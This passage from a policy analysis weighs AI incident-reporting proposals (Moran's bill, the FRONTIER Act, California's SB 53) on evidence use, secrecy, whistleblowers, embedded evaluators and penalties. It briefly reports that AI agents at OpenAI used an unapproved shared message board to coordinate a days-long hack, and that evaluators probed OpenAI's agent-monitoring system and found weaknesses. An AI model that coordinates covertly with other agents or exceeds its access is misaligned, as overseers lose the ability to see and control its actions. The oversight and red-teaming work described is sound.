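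Connecticut sets different limits in a voluntary program that runs from 2027 to 2030, described in *The Law of Stop* (2026). The state may approve up to five organizations to check whether AI models meet safety standards. Their evidence is admissible in certain private lawsuits over injury or property damage but not in state enforcement. Victims could therefore use evidence of a kind that Moran's bill would keep from everyone.

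A narrower bar would probably preserve most of the candor. It could protect the report and the company's analysis of what went wrong, but leave the underlying facts and ordinary business records available through normal legal means, even if the report prompted the search. A company that lied in its report would lose all protection.

### Secrecy and state access under the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, also introduced in the House of Representatives, does not prohibit using the reports as evidence, so a prosecutor could quote a developer's incident report in court. The bill protects reports mainly through secrecy. A developer that redacted a published report would have to explain the redactions and keep the removed text for five years. Only staff with a specific need to know could see the confidential incident reports and quarterly summaries.

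The FRONTIER Act exempts the licensed assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but has no similar clause for incident reports or the quarterly summaries of internal use. To withhold those, Commerce would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, and defend them request by request. Even the clause for assessors' reports may fail, because since 2009 a new statute that exempts records from disclosure has had to cite the relevant paragraph of FOIA. Moran's bill does so, but the FRONTIER Act cites only the section. A drafter could add one sentence that covers all three kinds of report and cites the paragraph.

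The FRONTIER Act would also let states see much more than Moran's bill would. Any state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and quarterly summaries, and could sue a developer for breaking the reporting rules unless the U.S. attorney general had already done so. A state could therefore act if a federal administration ignored violations by a company it liked. Under Moran's bill, only Commerce and the Justice Department could enforce the rules.

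States would give up a lot for this access. The bill would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, transparency about catastrophic risks, and outside auditing. "New" could allow California to keep its existing law, or it could cover every obligation beyond the federal ones. If the courts chose the second reading, opting in would become a state's main way to get information.

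### Reporting to a government that is also an opponent

A company in a dispute with the government may fear that officials will search its reports for information to use against it. This fear is easy to understand given Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when Anthropic sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense contracts.

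The courts have disagreed about the government's conduct. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, and on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

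The dispute didn't arise from a safety report. But a good description of weight security would show who at a company can alter its models, and an official could quote it as evidence of the same supposed risk.

Moran's bar might not prevent this. A designation is arguably a purchasing decision, not regulation or enforcement, and the exception for national security risks would probably cover it anyway. The FRONTIER Act has a different safeguard. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model for presenting an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders, and a developer could sue over any attempt to do so by other means. This might have blocked the June export controls if Commerce had justified them as a response to such a risk, but it wouldn't stop a designation based on some other danger.

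Government buyers, including the military, should be allowed to see the relevant findings. A general who is about to rely on a model has good reason to know if someone recently tampered with its weights. But an agency that acts against a developer because of a report should have to give written reasons and apply the same standard to the developer's competitors. A judge should be able to read the report in private and review the decision quickly. These steps would take honest officials little time and make a retaliatory decision much harder to defend.

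### Keeping the files from spies

The number of copies matters as well as their content. Suppose each office that stores the reports has a 1 percent chance of a serious breach every year. If only Commerce has them, the yearly risk is 1 percent. If 20 state attorneys general also keep copies, the chance that at least one of the 21 offices suffers a breach is

1 − 0.99^21 ≈ 0.19

or about 19 percent, assuming the breaches are independent. The true figure could be higher, since few state offices have much experience of resisting foreign intelligence services.

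State officials could read the reports on a secure federal system that records who opens each file, instead of keeping copies. The FRONTIER Act leaves the method of "secure transmission" to regulation, which could require such a system. Commerce could also store weapons findings separately from descriptions of companies' security, so that a spy who got into one part of the system would not get everything.

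Moran's bill also has a timing problem. Commerce would have 180 days to decide which developers must report and 180 days to establish procedures for protecting what they send, but the bill doesn't require the department to finish the protections first. The duty to report should begin only when a secure system is ready to receive the reports.

### Verification in California

Even a well-protected report may be wrong. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that officials may struggle to verify what companies write about their internal models, which outsiders can't test.

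*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment on November 10, examines how to put California's law into practice. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because they have much of the expertise, and on public bodies to check their claims. The study says California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment and must make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents. It also counts how officials sort incoming reports by urgency among the early choices that will shape the system for years.

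ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie study also calls for more capacity to check. ARI's criticism is a good reason to add inspections to any federal law copied from California's.

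Staffing may be the hardest part, because agencies and developers want to hire from the same small group of specialists. One of the study's writers has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which should help the office understand the reports it receives. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI.

### Employees who know about a missing report

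When a company hides an incident, someone inside it usually knows. California protects employees who raise concerns, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that the protection covers only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds evidence of a theft while repairing a server might not qualify. Contractors do a lot of the testing and maintenance that would reveal problems, but a California Assembly analysis of the final bill records that legislators removed them from the protections. Winshell (2025) criticizes these late changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

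New York's law and the two House bills have no equivalent protection. An employee could report through the FRONTIER Act's confidential channel for the public, but the bill would not stop the employer from firing someone it suspected of reporting. The EU does better. Its general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

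Employees have good reason to fear retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers in its sample suffered it, and that fear of it discouraged people in over 40 percent of cases. The paper recommends anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, help with visas for foreign staff, and rewards like those of U.S. financial regulators, which pay 10 to 30 percent of the penalty. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the reward for reporting one violation would be at most $300,000, which may not compensate a senior researcher for a lost career. Moran's bill would allow a penalty of $2 million a day, which over 100 days would bring a reward of $20 million to $60 million. That is probably more than anyone needs, so a federal program should cap rewards.

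#### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 raised the question of what staff may tell an outside evaluator. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. A week later, the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies in which they denied mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

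OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they also feared communications about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

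Nobody outside the company can tell from these statements whether the three broke a reasonable rule. A developer has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and employees who work on safety can make improper disclosures too. But the dispute could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was right. A reporting law could reduce the uncertainty by protecting employees who answer an evaluator's questions in good faith and within an agreed scope, which the company would have to put in writing. An independent official could then settle disputes about whether someone had exceeded that scope.

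#### Interviews

Employees who would never volunteer a tip might answer a direct question. Palisade Research proposed that Commerce interview employees from several teams every quarter. Regular interviews also give some protection to employees who report problems, since a manager can't easily tell which of, say, 20 interviewees mentioned one. Palisade also wanted companies to confirm that their nondisclosure agreements don't discourage staff from contacting the government.

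Whom officials choose to interview makes a large difference. Suppose ten employees in a company of 2,000 know about an unreported incident. If officials interview 20 employees at random, they have about a 10 percent chance of reaching at least one of the ten. If all ten work in a security team of 100 and officials choose the 20 at random from that team, the chance is about 90 percent. Employees who know about an incident must also be willing to talk, so interviews need the same protection from retaliation as tips.

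### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

States have begun to set up outside checks. Illinois requires yearly audits of major developers. In September 2026, California created a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

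A yearly audit may come too late to find a hidden incident, so evaluators who work inside a company could be more useful. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises over six days. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the start of their report, the agents had used an unapproved shared message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. Officials would want that kind of detail in any full report on a control incident.

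METR wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. A commenter on LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also appeared, argued against calling the work independent because the company could remove passages and refuse access in future. That is a fair criticism of the arrangement, but such evaluators can still publish unwelcome findings. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses.

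Both companies then made longer commitments. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

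These arrangements are voluntary, so an evaluator who expects to need access next year has a reason to soften its criticism this year. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem for very large developers. Its licensed assessors would send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after an incident, and would have to revoke an assessor's license if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the developer would still choose and hire its assessor, and because the bill would protect assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, losing the license would be nearly the only penalty a careless assessor faced.

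The evaluators' most valuable task under a reporting rule would be to compare the company's internal incident records with the reports it has filed and tell the agency directly about anything missing.

### Penalties

A penalty deters a company only if the company thinks it might get caught. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lost business, and the developer has a 10 percent chance of being caught if it says nothing for 100 days. The table shows the largest penalty it could expect under each law. The California figure counts the silence as a single violation. Legislators there cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly's analysis.

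| Instrument | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at a 10 percent chance | At a 30 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| FRONTIER Act, at $1 million a day | $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, at $2 million a day | $200 million | $20 million | $60 million |

At a 10 percent chance of detection, hiding the incident is cheaper than reporting it under all three. Reporting becomes cheaper only under Moran's bill, and only once interviews, tips and evaluators have raised the chance to 30 percent. The calculation leaves out the damage to a company's reputation when a cover-up becomes public, which might exceed any fine.

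Daily penalties can discourage a company from reporting its own mistake. Suppose that in June a developer finds an incident it should have reported in March. Moran's bill lets Commerce use a report to enforce the deadline, so reporting the incident would give Commerce proof of a 90-day violation, with a penalty of up to $180 million. Commerce would have to consider good faith when setting the amount, but a lawyer might still advise the company not to report. The law should set a small fixed penalty, or none, for a company that corrects an honest omission within a week of finding it, and reserve daily fines for companies that knowingly failed to report.
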